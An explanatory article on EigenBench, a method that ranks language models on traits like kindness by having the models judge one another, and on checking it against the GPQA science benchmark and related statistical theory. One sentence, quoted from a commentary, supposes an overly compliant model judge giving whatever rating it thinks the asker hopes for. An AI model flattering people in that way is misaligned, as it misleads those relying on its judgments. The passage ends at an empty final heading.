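# Ranking language models on subjective traits without an answer key, and checking such rankings against GPQA

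## Subjective traits, answer keys and the GPQA test

Developers and outside testers compare large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that every model attempts under the same conditions. Most benchmarks have an answer key, a list of correct answers, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match. No such key exists for traits such as kindness or loyalty, so researchers have looked for label-free rankings, which order models without a key or human verdicts. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) proposed a method in which the models judge one another's responses and a calculation combines the verdicts. To test it, they ran it on GPQA, a hard science exam that does have a key, and checked whether it could rank the models correctly without using the key.

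### Two questions about one model

With an answer key, someone who knows no chemistry can grade a model's answers to chemistry questions. *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, reproduces a sample question in which two chemists are leaving their laboratory and one complains that her compounds are "on top of each other". The model has to pick the most likely meaning from four options. The correct answer, A, is that the compounds have similar polarities. Such compounds travel about the same distance in chromatography, a common way of separating a mixture, so their spots overlap. To grade the answer, a short script only has to check whether the model chose A, and it can count the matches over hundreds of questions.

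A subjective trait is a property on which competent judges can reasonably disagree, such as how kind a model is. Suppose a user has quit a job to write a novel and pastes in a poor first chapter. One response praises the ambition and urges the user to keep going. Another gently points out that the dialogue is wooden and that some paid work might be worth keeping. Plenty of sensible people would pick each response as the kinder one. Chang and colleagues write that one person's "kind" may be another person's "fawning", and they expect reasonable judges to differ even over whether a given response shows genuine caring or performative concern.

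An answer key can be missing for two different reasons. An open problem in chemistry has a correct answer, but nobody has found it yet, or finding it would cost too much. With kindness, spending more money and consulting more experts would mostly produce more opinions, and some disagreement would remain. The trait is still not arbitrary, since anyone would call a reply that mocks a grieving user unkind. A ranking of models by kindness could therefore be quite meaningful at the extremes but much less so in the middle.

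Developers want to measure subjective traits anyway, because they already train for them. In character training, a developer writes a list of criteria, called a constitution, for the character a model should have. The developer then fine-tunes the model towards it (continues its training on a narrower set of examples), often using feedback from another language model instead of from people. Researchers still judge whether the training has worked largely by reading outputs and forming an impression, which Chang and colleagues describe as a "vibe check". Such impressions are hard to compare from one month to another or to give to a customer. With a score, a developer could follow a trait from version to version, and users with other values could have their own leaderboards. Chang and colleagues wrote constitutions for conservatism and deep ecology as well as for kindness. They also suggest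 that the traits people value most tend to be hard to measure because once a trait is easy to quantify, developers optimise for it and the number stops being a good measure. Presumably this could also happen to a kindness score.

A simpler alternative is to ask the models to rate themselves. Chang and colleagues had eight models do this on a scale from 1 to 7 for each criterion. On kindness, Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score and Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest score in the group, but the ranking by peer judgment put Claude third and Grok sixth. This disagreement doesn't show that self-ratings are worthless, though they may be, because it is still an open question whether the peer ranking should be the standard.

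### How GPQA was made, and how far to trust its key

GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. David Rein and colleagues published the benchmark in 2023. It consists of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which the team paid specialists to write so that skilled non-experts could not answer them with a search engine. Two other experts in the same field tried each question, one before and one after a round of revision. Three skilled non-experts also tried it with full access to the web. The experts earned close to $100 an hour on average, and the whole project cost about $120,000.

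There are three sets, each a selection from the one before:

- The extended set holds every question the writers submitted, before any filtering.
- The main set has 448 questions. Chang and colleagues used this one.
- The Diamond set has 198. A question got in if both experts answered it correctly (or one did and the other had made a demonstrable slip) and most of the non-experts got it wrong. Nearly all published scores are for Diamond.

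On the extended set, the experts chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. Rein's team reviewed the disagreements and found that in a quarter of them the expert had described their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. Non-experts scored 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), after spending more than half an hour per question on average. Blind guessing would score 25%. Testers often print the 65% next to Diamond scores, as Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* does. This is misleading because Diamond includes only questions on which experts succeeded, so expert accuracy there has to be much higher.

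If experts agree on 74% of the extended set, up to 26% of its questions may contain an error, be ambiguous or lack a single right option. The true share is probably lower, because experts also make mistakes they never notice. It should be much lower still for Diamond, but not zero, because an expert can choose the keyed answer for a bad reason. A flawed question may also still be answerable. One physics question in GPQA refers to the Kraus operators of a quantum state, although only a quantum channel has them, and also contains a wrong coefficient. Physicists could still find the keyed option by ruling out the ones that break basic conditions.

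*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) presents a statistical search for suspect answer keys, based on which models answer which items correctly. The search flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions it covered, but none is a confirmed error. On such questions, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones converged on the same option, which the key marks as wrong. A mistaken key would produce that pattern, but so would a good distractor (a wrong option that looks right), and GPQA's writers put effort into their distractors. The audit treats the keys as correct. If they are, strong models can agree on a wrong answer, which is a problem for any method that takes their agreement as a sign of truth.

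### Why the test no longer orders the strongest models

GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond around the time of the benchmark's release. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score at Artificial Analysis, 96.3%. The same model scored 96.1% at another effort setting, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's table of 1 September 2026 with 95.45%, and the top fifteen models in that table were all within 2.8 percentage points of each other.

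One Diamond question is worth about half a point, so the 2.8 points separating those fifteen models amount to five or six questions. If we treat the 198 questions as a sample of all the similar questions that could have been asked, a model that would get 95% right in the long run has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in its score) of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 198), or about 1.5 points. The gap between two models has a larger standard error, a little over 2 points, because chance affects both scores. This shrinks somewhat because both models answer the same questions, but hardly enough to rank fifteen models within 2.8 points of each other.

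The testing set-up also adds noise. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3% at one company and 94.4% at the other, a larger difference than the one between first and third place in Vals AI's table. Doubtful answer keys hardly matter when models score 50%, but they begin to matter at these scores. A model that scores 96.3% gets about seven questions wrong, the same number that the experts in *FindTheFlaws* marked as unreliable, though not necessarily the same questions. A further improvement in score could mean that a model is better at science or better at predicting what a question writer mistakenly believed.

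The testers have acted on this. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that scores have no room left to rise. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* records that the company dropped Diamond from its composite index in September 2026, though it still tests new models on it. Epoch AI dates GPQA's saturation to the winter of 2025, two years after its release. That is a long time for a benchmark in this field, and Epoch AI credits the costly expert review.

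Saturation matters for checking a ranking method only if all the models in the check score near the top. In Vals AI's table, GPT-3.5 scores 30.6%, GPT-4o Mini 44.2% and Llama 4 Maverick 69.4%, and luck or errors in the answer key could not plausibly reverse that order. Chang and colleagues chose fifteen models of widely varying ability, including these three. If their test were repeated with only the leading models of late 2026, there would be no reliable order to check the method against.

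### Measuring how well two rankings agree

To say how close a method came to the right order, one needs a number for the agreement between two rankings. The usual choice is Kendall's tau. Go through every pair of items and note whether the two rankings put that pair in the same order. If C pairs agree and D pairs are reversed, and there are no ties, then

tau = (C − D) / (C + D).

Four models make six pairs. Say the answer key puts them in the order W, X, Y, Z, from best to worst. Four orders that a method might return:

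| Order from the method | Pairs that agree | Pairs reversed | tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y, Z | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| X, W, Y, Z | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| X, Y, Z, W | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Z, Y, X, W | 0 | 6 | −1 |

The number of reversed pairs is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours needed to restore the right order. In the third row, the method ranks the best model last but keeps the others in the right order. Moving that one model back to first place takes three swaps, so tau falls to zero.

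A high tau is more likely to arise by chance on a short list than on a long one. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, and four of those have at most one reversed pair, so a random ordering would score 0.67 or higher one time in six. On a list of fifteen, the same value would be very unlikely by chance. Tau also doesn't account for the size of the gaps between models. Reversing a pair lowers it by the same amount whether the two models are half a point or thirty points apart, although with a half-point gap the reversed order may not be an error.

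### From a science exam to a ranking of values

Psychologists distinguish two ways of showing that a measure of something like anxiety works. The first is to compare it with an outside measure that people already trust. A short depression questionnaire has criterion validity if it identifies the same patients as a careful clinical interview, which is the criterion. The second is to show that the score captures the trait it is named after, not something that merely accompanies the trait. This is called construct validity, and the evidence for it is usually indirect, such as whether the score separates groups known to differ in the trait and whether it stays the same when something irrelevant changes. A kindness score that actually tracked response length or flattery would lack construct validity, even if it was stable and many judges agreed on it.

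The GPQA test is a test of criterion validity. The criterion is accuracy on science questions, as measured by the answer key. The method did well, with a tau of about 0.77. Chang and colleagues write that this result "strongly supports" their claim that the method can produce "meaningful and interpretable rankings for subjective traits". They have other evidence, including a comparison with human judges, but they also treat the GPQA result as evidence in its own right. Their argument is roughly that the method recovers a known order on GPQA without seeing the key, and the calculation is the same whether or not a key exists, so the order it gives for values can be trusted as well.

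They also think the result may carry over to tasks such as long-horizon planning, where answers exist but are difficult or expensive to check. That seems reasonable at first, because hiding the key to a science exam is a fair imitation of not knowing the answers. It is a much poorer imitation of judging kindness, where two competent judges can disagree without either being wrong. Extending the result from GPQA to values requires the further premise that whatever allowed the models to rank one another correctly on science also applies when they judge one another's character. This premise matters for more than one method, since Artificial Analysis already runs a benchmark that scores models on 30 judged personality traits.

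## How peer judgments become a ranking

EigenBench combines thousands of verdicts, each comparing two responses, into one score per model. Its inputs are a group of models, a constitution and a set of scenarios, which are short prompts for the models to answer. Most of the later steps are standard statistics, but the last one, which sets how much each judge's opinion counts, is unusual.

### Collecting the verdicts

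Chang and colleagues took most of their scenarios from r/AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions such as "What's the purpose of life?" For each scenario, the procedure picks two candidates and a judge at random. The sampling rule allows the judge to be one of the candidates, so a model will sometimes judge its own response.

The candidates receive the scenario and an instruction to answer in character without mentioning that they are AI. They do not see the constitution or any indication that another model will judge their answers. The score therefore reflects how a model answers by default, which may differ from how it would answer if asked to be kind.

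The judge first reads the criteria, the scenario and one response, and writes a short reflection on how well that response fits the criteria. It then does the same for the other response. In a final prompt, it receives both responses and both reflections, without the candidates' names, and answers 1 if the first response is better, 2 if the second is better, or 0 for a tie.

The kindness constitution has eight criteria. One favours the response that considers everyone it might affect, and another favours actual caring over "performative concern". The judge can give a separate verdict on each criterion in a single reply, which saves money and yields eight data points per comparison. The later calculation treats these verdicts as independent, but a judge that finds a response warm will probably favour it on most of the criteria, so the eight verdicts provide less evidence than eight independent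 ones would.

The conference slides by Chang and colleagues include one comparison, in which DeepSeek v3 and Grok 4 are asked how humans will become extinct. DeepSeek answers in the voice of a wisecracking old-timer who expects humanity to trip over its own shoelaces. Grok's answer is also chatty, but it reflects on human fragility and adds that extinction isn't inevitable. Claude 4 Sonnet, as the judge, picks Grok's response for compassion and goodwill and criticizes DeepSeek's "cynical mockery". DeepSeek may have used that voice partly because it was instructed to answer in character. If so, a kindness score depends partly on the character a model invents when none is specified.

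Each comparison takes five model calls: two for the responses, two for the reflections and one for the verdict. The number of possible judge-pair combinations grows roughly with the cube of the number of models, from 224 for eight models to 24,642 for 37, the largest group that Chang and colleagues tested. They have since proposed replacing the pairs with direct judgments, whose number would grow only with the square.

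### Judges that contradict themselves

Language models that compare two texts often favour one position, such as the first. EigenBench therefore collects each comparison in both orders. If the judge picks one candidate in the first order and the other in the second, EigenBench changes both verdicts to ties. If the judge picks a candidate in one order and declares a tie in the other, EigenBench keeps both verdicts.

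Chang and colleagues also tested whether the separate reflections make judges more consistent. Five small or older models judged the same scenarios twice. In one run they reflected and chose in a single reply, and in the other they wrote the reflections first, as described above. Neither run allowed ties. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the single reply and the figure after it is for separate reflections. A cycle means a judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

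| Judge | Chose the first response in both orders | Chose the second response in both orders | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2% → 2% | 40% → 26% | 11% → 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14% → 5% | 7% → 10% | 5% → 3% |
| GPT 4o Mini | 9% → 13% | 18% → 2% | 7% → 3% |
| GPT 4.1 Nano | 42% → 24% | 3% → 3% | 15% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% → 17% | 4% → 2% | 7% → 3% |

The average judge contradicted itself on 32% of pairs with a single reply and on 21% with separate reflections, counting both kinds of order bias. A judge that tossed a coin would contradict itself on half of pairs and produce cycles in a quarter of triples. With separate reflections, cycles became rarer for every judge, but order bias did not fall for all of them. GPT 4o Mini went from favouring the second response to favouring the first.

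Reflection helps, but these judges still contradicted themselves on about a fifth of pairs, so EigenBench also needs the rule about ties. Under that rule, a tie in the data can mean either that the judge found the responses equally good or that it strongly preferred one position on the page, and the calculation treats both cases the same way.

### From verdicts to strengths

The usual starting point for paired comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a positive number called its strength. An item's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so an item of strength 4 has a four in five chance of beating an item of strength 1. The model doesn't allow ties. Davidson's 1970 extension adds them by giving a tie a weight proportional to the square root of the product of the two strengths. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth,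 Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) explains and generalises this extension.

EigenBench uses the combined Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, but each judge has its own set of strengths, because two judges may read the same constitution differently. Write s_ij for the strength of candidate j in the eyes of judge i. When judge i compares candidates j and k, the probabilities are:

P(i prefers j) = s_ij / Z

P(i prefers k) = s_ik / Z

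P(i declares a tie) = λ_i √(s_ij s_ik) / Z

Z is the sum of the three numerators, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tie parameter λ_i (lambda) describes how readily judge i declares a tie. With strengths of 4 and 1 and λ_i = 1, the numerators are 4, 1 and 2, so the stronger candidate wins 57% of the time, the weaker one wins 14% of the time, and they tie 29% of the time.

A tie is most likely between two equally strong models, where its probability is λ/(2 + λ), or one in three when λ = 1. If we leave out the ties, the remaining verdicts follow the plain Bradley-Terry model.

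The strengths themselves come from two lists of numbers, or vectors:

s_ij = exp(u_i · v_j)

The vector v_j describes candidate j, and u_i gives the weight judge i puts on each coordinate of v_j. The dot means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. Suppose the two coordinates are warmth and candour. Candidate A is warm, with v = (1, 0), and candidate B is candid, with v = (0, 1). A judge with u = (1, 0.2) puts most weight on warmth. For this judge, A has strength exp(1) = 2.72 and B has strength exp(0.2) = 1.22, so A wins 69% of the comparisons that don't end in a tie. For a judge with u = (0.2, 1), the figures are reversed.

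Nobody specifies what the coordinates stand for. The program starts with small random vectors and adjusts u, v and λ step by step until the recorded verdicts are as probable as possible. Researchers can then try to interpret the coordinates. In one run, Chang and colleagues had a single model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, play twenty historical figures who judged one another's kindness. The judge vectors lined up roughly from secular to sacred, with Feynman and Lenin at one end and Pope Francis at the other.

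Chang and colleagues also had to choose the number of coordinates. With one coordinate, they explain, all judges interpret the constitution the same way and differ only in how strong their preferences are. With as many coordinates as models, each judge can have an unrelated set of preferences. In each experiment, they tried several numbers and kept the one that best predicted verdicts held back from the fitting. This was often the largest number, although in small groups two coordinates did almost as well.

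Firth and colleagues point out that when every pair is compared equally often, the fitted strengths put the items in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. Counting points would then be enough to rank the items for a single judge. But EigenBench's random sampling doesn't guarantee that pairs are compared equally often, and the next step needs the sizes of the strengths as well as their order.

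### From strengths to trust

The judges' strengths are combined into one table, the trust matrix. Row i holds the probability that judge i would pick each model as the best after reading all N models' responses to a scenario, tossing a coin if two tied for first place. No judge actually makes this choice, so the probabilities are inferred from the pairwise verdicts. The calculation uses Firth and colleagues' extension of Davidson's model to larger sets, but leaves out ties among three or more models.

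For judge i, candidate j gets the weight

w_ij = s_ij + ½ λ_i × (the sum of √(s_ij s_ik) over every other candidate k)

and its entry in the trust matrix is its share of the row:

T_ij = w_ij / (w_i1 + w_i2 + … + w_iN)

The first term of the weight represents outright wins, and the second represents half of the two-way ties. If a judge gives three candidates strengths of 4, 1 and 1 and never declares ties (λ = 0), its row is (0.67, 0.17, 0.17). The row becomes (0.55, 0.23, 0.23) with λ = 1 and (0.46, 0.27, 0.27) with λ = 4. Frequent ties flatten a row, and a flat row has little influence on the final order because it gives every candidate a similar weight. This helps justify the rule about contradictory verdicts, since a judge that mostly responds to position collects many ties and so loses influence.

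Because trust is based on first choices, a model whose kindness every judge finds decent but unremarkable can rank below one that half the judges love and the other half dislike. Suppose two judges count equally and never declare ties. One gives candidates P, Q and R strengths of 9, 3 and 1, and the other gives them 1, 3 and 9. Across the two judges, Q wins half of its comparisons with P and half of its comparisons with R. But its average trust is only 0.23, against 0.38 for each of the others, because it is neither judge's favourite. This way of treating disagreement about kindness is debatable, and it follows from the formula without anyone having argued for it.

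### Weighting the judges

The simplest way to combine the rows is to average them. EigenBench uses a weighted average instead, in which the weight of each judge is its own final score. If t_i is the trust score of model i, the rule is

t_j = t_1 T_1j + t_2 T_2j + … + t_N T_Nj

or t = tT for short. This looks circular, since each score depends on all the others. It still has a solution, and only one once we require the scores to add up to 1. Mathematicians call such a vector a left eigenvector of T, which explains the first half of the method's name. To find it, start with equal weights, compute the scores, use those scores as the new weights, and repeat until nothing changes noticeably.

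Here is an example with three models. Each row shows how one judge divides its trust.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Judge 2 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Judge 3 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

With equal weights, the scores are the column averages: 0.600, 0.193 and 0.207. Model 3 is narrowly ahead of model 2, as one might expect since two of the three judges prefer it to model 2.

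In the second round, these scores become the weights, so judge 1 has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.4 between them. Model 2 gets 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.14 = 0.236, and model 3 gets 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.26 = 0.164. Model 1 stays at 0.600. A third round changes nothing, so the final scores are (0.600, 0.236, 0.164). Second and third place have swapped because model 1, which every judge ranks first, scores model 2 above model 3. The same procedure works for a larger matrix but usually takes more rounds.

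Chang and colleagues also explain the scores by imagining that the models take turns as judge, with each judge passing the role to the model whose answer it rates highest. A model's trust score is the share of time it spends as judge over a long period. In the example, model 1 would be judge 60% of the time.

For publication, they convert trust scores to the scale of Elo ratings, familiar from chess:

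Elo = 1500 + 400 log10(N t)

A model with the average trust score, 1/N, gets a rating of 1500, and a tenfold difference in trust score corresponds to 400 points. The three models above would get 1602, 1440 and 1377. These ratings are relative to the group, so if every model became equally more callous and the judges' preferences between them stayed the same, no rating would change.

### The premise, and where it came from

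Weighting judges by their own scores makes sense only if models that show a trait are also better at judging it. Chang and colleagues call this a key premise of their method, and their slides put it as "kinder models are also better judges of kindness". They are not sure it holds for every trait, and suggest that plainspoken models may be no better than others at recognising plain speech. *Notes on EigenBench*, a reader's commentary, adds that an excessively compliant judge might be bad at judging excessive compliance, because it would tend to give whatever rating it thinks the asker hopes for. A later section covers the evidence on whether this premise holds.

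The mathematics comes from web search. In the late 1990s, Jon Kleinberg, and then Sergey Brin and Larry Page, ranked web pages by the links between them. Brin and Page's method, PageRank, was the basis of Google. In PageRank, a page is important if important pages link to it. This definition is circular, like t = tT, and repeated calculation resolves both.

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) applied the idea to file-sharing networks, where some users passed off fake or broken files as real ones. Each computer rated the others it had downloaded from. The algorithm scaled each computer's ratings to add up to 1, so that nobody gained influence by inflating their friends' ratings, and then weighted each rating by the rater's reputation. EigenBench takes its method of weighting judges from this algorithm.

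Kamvar and colleagues assumed that computers which share genuine files also tend to report honestly. This is plausible because someone who spreads fakes has a reason to lie about who else does. The premise is harder to defend for language models, because that reason doesn't apply to an unkind model judging kindness. If the model judges poorly, it must be because it fails to recognise kindness or gives it too little weight, and neither follows directly from how it answers questions on Reddit.

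EigenTrust also had a safeguard that the basic version of EigenBench lacks. A group of dishonest computers could rate one another highly to raise their own scores. To prevent this, Kamvar and colleagues gave part of the weight in every round to a few computers that the network's designers already trusted. They called these computers essential to the algorithm. For kindness, it is hard to know which models to trust in this way. ValueArena (2026), a public website for EigenBench leaderboards, gives part of the weight in every round to all judges equally. That guarantees each judge some influence but adds no information from outside the group. The site also warns that a bias shared by all its judges "still shows up as 'truth'".

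Scott Aaronson's blog post "Eigenmorality" (in *Archive for June, 2014*) directly inspired EigenBench. It describes an idea he had at sixteen, that a moral person cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. This definition is circular too, so one could start everyone with the same number of morality credits and update the credits until they stop changing.

Aaronson's former student Tyler Singer-Clark tried this on simple programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate with a partner or exploit them. In one version, refusing to cooperate counted as zero, and the program that always cooperated came first. In the other, refusing counted as negative, which rewarded players for punishing the wicked, and the same program fell below the median. Aaronson concludes that choosing between such measures is a moral judgment. EigenBench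 resembles the first version because the entries of its trust matrix are never negative, so a model that everyone considers cruel still has a little influence, and its approval never counts against the models it favours.

Aaronson also gives a counterexample, a society in which 98% of people are kind to each other and cruel to the remaining 2%, who are kind to each other and cruel to everyone else. Under both versions, the majority scores as almost perfectly good and the minority as almost perfectly evil. Something similar could happen when language models interpret a trait differently. If most models in a group treat kindness as reassurance and one treats it as candour, that one will probably get a low score, which will then reduce the weight of its judgments.

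### Kindness, conservatism and deep ecology

Chang and colleagues ran the whole procedure on eight models from 2025, with about 30,000 comparisons over 1,000 r/AskReddit scenarios for each constitution. The conservatism criteria come from ten principles by the American writer Russell Kirk and include respect for custom and suspicion of utopian ideals. Deep ecology is an environmental philosophy that values all living things for their own sake, and its criteria include support for lower energy use and a gradual decline in the human population. The resulting Elo scores were:

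| Place | Kindness | Conservatism | Deep ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1551 | Grok 4, 1529 | Kimi K2, 1603 |
| 2 | Qwen 3, 1538 | Claude 4 Sonnet, 1520 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1530 |
| 3 | Claude 4 Sonnet, 1530 | DeepSeek v3, 1516 | Qwen 3, 1526 |
| 4 | Kimi K2, 1493 | Llama 4 Maverick, 1514 | Claude 4 Sonnet, 1482 |
| 5 | GPT 4.1, 1489 | GPT 4.1, 1505 (tied) | Llama 4 Maverick, 1472 |
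| 6 | Grok 4, 1484 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1505 (tied) | GPT 4.1, 1450 |
| 7 | DeepSeek v3, 1447 | Qwen 3, 1452 | DeepSeek v3, 1435 |
| 8 | Llama 4 Maverick, 1435 | Kimi K2, 1439 | Grok 4, 1426 |

The three rankings are clearly different. Kimi K2 is first for deep ecology and last for conservatism, and Grok 4 is the reverse. Kendall's tau between those two rankings is about −0.6, while kindness and deep ecology agree moderately, at 0.5. If the judges had just rewarded the best-written response each time, the three rankings would be similar, so the constitution does affect the verdicts. But the judges might not be applying it correctly and might, for instance, be responding to a few words associated with environmentalism or tradition.

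Many of the gaps are small. The top six models for conservatism are within 24 points of each other, and a 24-point difference means one model has about 15% more trust than another. For deep ecology, the scores are more spread out but also less certain, because few questions on r/AskReddit have much to do with ecology and the judges declared many ties. ValueArena calculates its margins of error by redrawing individual verdicts at random and recalculating the scores. It notes that these margins are too narrow when there are few scenarios, because redrawing verdicts doesn't remove the advantage a model gets from a scenario that happens to suit it.

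We can also estimate the judges' weights by running the Elo formula backwards. For kindness, the most trusted judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a trust score of about 0.168, roughly twice the 0.086 of the least trusted, Llama 4 Maverick. Equal weights would be 0.125. The weights were much less concentrated than in the three-model example, where a single judge held 60%. On this leaderboard, the weighting probably changed the order only of models that were nearly tied, if it changed the order at all. Most of the ranking must come from what the judges have in common, including any errors they share.

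## Theory: when agreement can replace an answer key

Judges can agree because they all recognised the right answer or because they all made the same mistake. For multiple-choice questions, a short calculation shows when agreement indicates accuracy and when it is misleading. Statisticians and anthropologists developed much of the remaining theory before language models were used to judge each other.

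### Agreement on a four-option question

Suppose a model grades four-option questions by working out its own answer and approving any response that gives the same option. Call the judge's accuracy a and the candidate's accuracy b, and suppose their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one tells us nothing about whether the other is right. Both are right with probability ab. Both are wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and if each spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options, they pick the same one a third of the time. Altogether,

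P(agree) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/3

When the candidate's accuracy rises by one percentage point, agreement changes by (4a − 1)/3 points. Agreement therefore rises with accuracy only if a is above 1/4, the accuracy of random guessing.

| Judge's accuracy | Agreement with a 40% candidate | With a 60% candidate | With an 80% candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 18% | 14% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
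| 60% | 32% | 41% | 51% |
| 90% | 38% | 55% | 73% |

The 60% judge ranks all three candidates correctly, including the one that is better than it, so a judge doesn't have to be better than the models it judges. The 90% judge separates the candidates more clearly, which is a reason to give better judges more weight.

The same reasoning applies to pairwise verdicts like EigenBench's. Suppose the judge prefers whichever candidate matches its own answer and declares a tie when both or neither do. Then one candidate's wins minus its losses, as a share of questions, equal the difference between the two candidates' rates of agreement with the judge. The 80% candidate would win about nine more comparisons per hundred than it lost against the 60% candidate.

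The threshold also depends on how evenly errors are spread, because a good distractor is chosen more often than the other wrong answers. If two wrong answers coincide with probability c instead of 1/3, the judge's accuracy must exceed c/(1 + c) for its agreement to favour better candidates. When every error falls on the same distractor, c is 1 and the judge's accuracy must exceed 50%. GPT-3.5 scored 30.6% on GPQA Diamond, so as a judge it would favour worse candidates once c passed 0.44.

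### When the judge and the candidate share errors

Agreement can favour the worse model when errors are not independent. The judge is right 60% of the time, and it matches a candidate that is right 80% of the time and errs independently on about 51% of questions. Another candidate is right only 60% of the time, but it misses exactly the questions that the judge misses and picks the same wrong option on 90% of them. It agrees with the judge on the 60% of questions that both get right and on another 0.9 × 40% = 36%, for a total of 96%.

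Even if the weaker candidate never picked the same wrong option as the judge, it would still agree with the judge on 60% of questions, which is more than 51%.

Models may miss the same questions because some questions are harder than others. As an extreme case, suppose that every model answers correctly up to its own limit of difficulty and picks a wrong option at random on anything harder. A judge with 60% accuracy then agrees with an 80% candidate on 67% of questions and with a 60% candidate on 73%. In this case, a judge agrees most with candidates exactly as accurate as itself. A judge stronger than all the candidates would still rank them correctly, so difficulty distorts the ranking most when weak judges rank strong candidates. A later section gives measured rates of how often real models make the same mistakes.

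### Juries

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved in 1785 that under some conditions the individual errors of many judges cancel out. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a jury chooses between two options, such as guilty and innocent, by majority vote. The jurors vote independently, and each has the same chance p of being right. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. With p = 0.6, it is 65% for three jurors, 85% for 25 and about 98% for 101. With p = 0.4, adding jurors lowers the majority's chance of being right, which is only 15% for a jury of 25.

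We can't tell from the votes alone which of these situations we are in. The political theorist Robert Goodin notes that if a large electorate splits 60 to 40, the voters' average competence must be either 0.60 or 0.40. We have to assume that the voters do better than chance, and the more elaborate methods below need a similar assumption.

Independence is the premise less likely to hold in practice. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. According to Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, one common cause is that jurors usually see the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading in one trial out of ten, even a jury of a thousand careful people will get about one trial in ten wrong. Similarly, if language models have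 learned a popular misconception from the same web pages, adding more of them to the jury would not help much.

### Estimating error rates without the truth

Condorcet's theorem assumes that all jurors are equally good, so it can't be used to rank them. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses that problem for medical records, where doctors can disagree about a patient and nobody has the true answer. In their model, as described in the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, each rater has a set of error rates, which are the chances of reporting each category when a given category is the true one. A rater who systematically confuses two conditions can therefore still be informative.

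A typical calculation runs as follows:

1. Guess the true answer for each item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's reports with these guesses and estimate the rater's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to work out how probable each answer is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

On a yes/no question with the two kinds of error equally likely, the third step gives a rater of accuracy p the weight ln(p/(1 − p)). A 90% rater gets 2.20 and a 60% rater gets 0.41, so one 90% rater outvotes five 60% raters who all disagree with it. This arithmetic assumes that the five raters make errors independently. If they tend to make the same errors, they should count for less, but the procedure cannot detect this.

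Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure". Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, are less confident in it. Each round makes the recorded answers more probable under the model, but the process can settle on an explanation that is better than similar ones without being the best overall. Starting from a poor majority vote can lead to a poor result.

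### Ranking by an eigenvector

Parisi and colleagues replace the repeated guessing with a direct calculation for yes/no questions. They measure a rater by its balanced accuracy π, the average of its accuracy on items where the truth is yes and on items where it is no. A coin-tosser has π = 0.5. With yes coded as +1 and no as −1, they prove that the covariance of two different raters' answers, which measures how strongly the answers rise and fall together, is

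cov(i, j) = (1 − d²)(2π_i − 1)(2π_j − 1)

Here d is the share of items whose true answer is yes minus the share whose true answer is no. The factor that depends on d is the same for every pair, so apart from it each entry is a number for rater i times a number for rater j. A table with this form is called rank one. Its leading eigenvector lists the raters' numbers up to a common scale, and sorting them ranks the raters. Only the diagonal entries, which pair each rater with itself, do not fit this form, and the method fills them in separately.

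The proof assumes that the raters' errors are independent given the true answer. Under that assumption, the ranking is guaranteed to be correct as the number of questions approaches infinity, and the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. The eigenvector fits the covariances equally well with all its signs flipped, so Parisi and colleagues suggest choosing the sign by assuming that most raters do better than chance.

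They simulated 100 raters, some worse than chance, answering 600 questions. The best rater came first in at least 80% of runs and among the top five in more than 99%. They also applied 33 machine-learning programs to 17 real datasets. Where independence roughly held, the leading eigenvalue made up more than 80% of the total, close to the rank-one pattern. In datasets where many programs did little better than chance, it made up about 51% on average. In a few others, many programs made identical errors.

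EigenBench also ranks models by a leading eigenvector, but its trust matrix records how the models rate one another's responses, whereas Parisi and colleagues compare two raters' answers to the same questions. Their guarantee therefore doesn't automatically apply to EigenBench.

### Culture as an answer key

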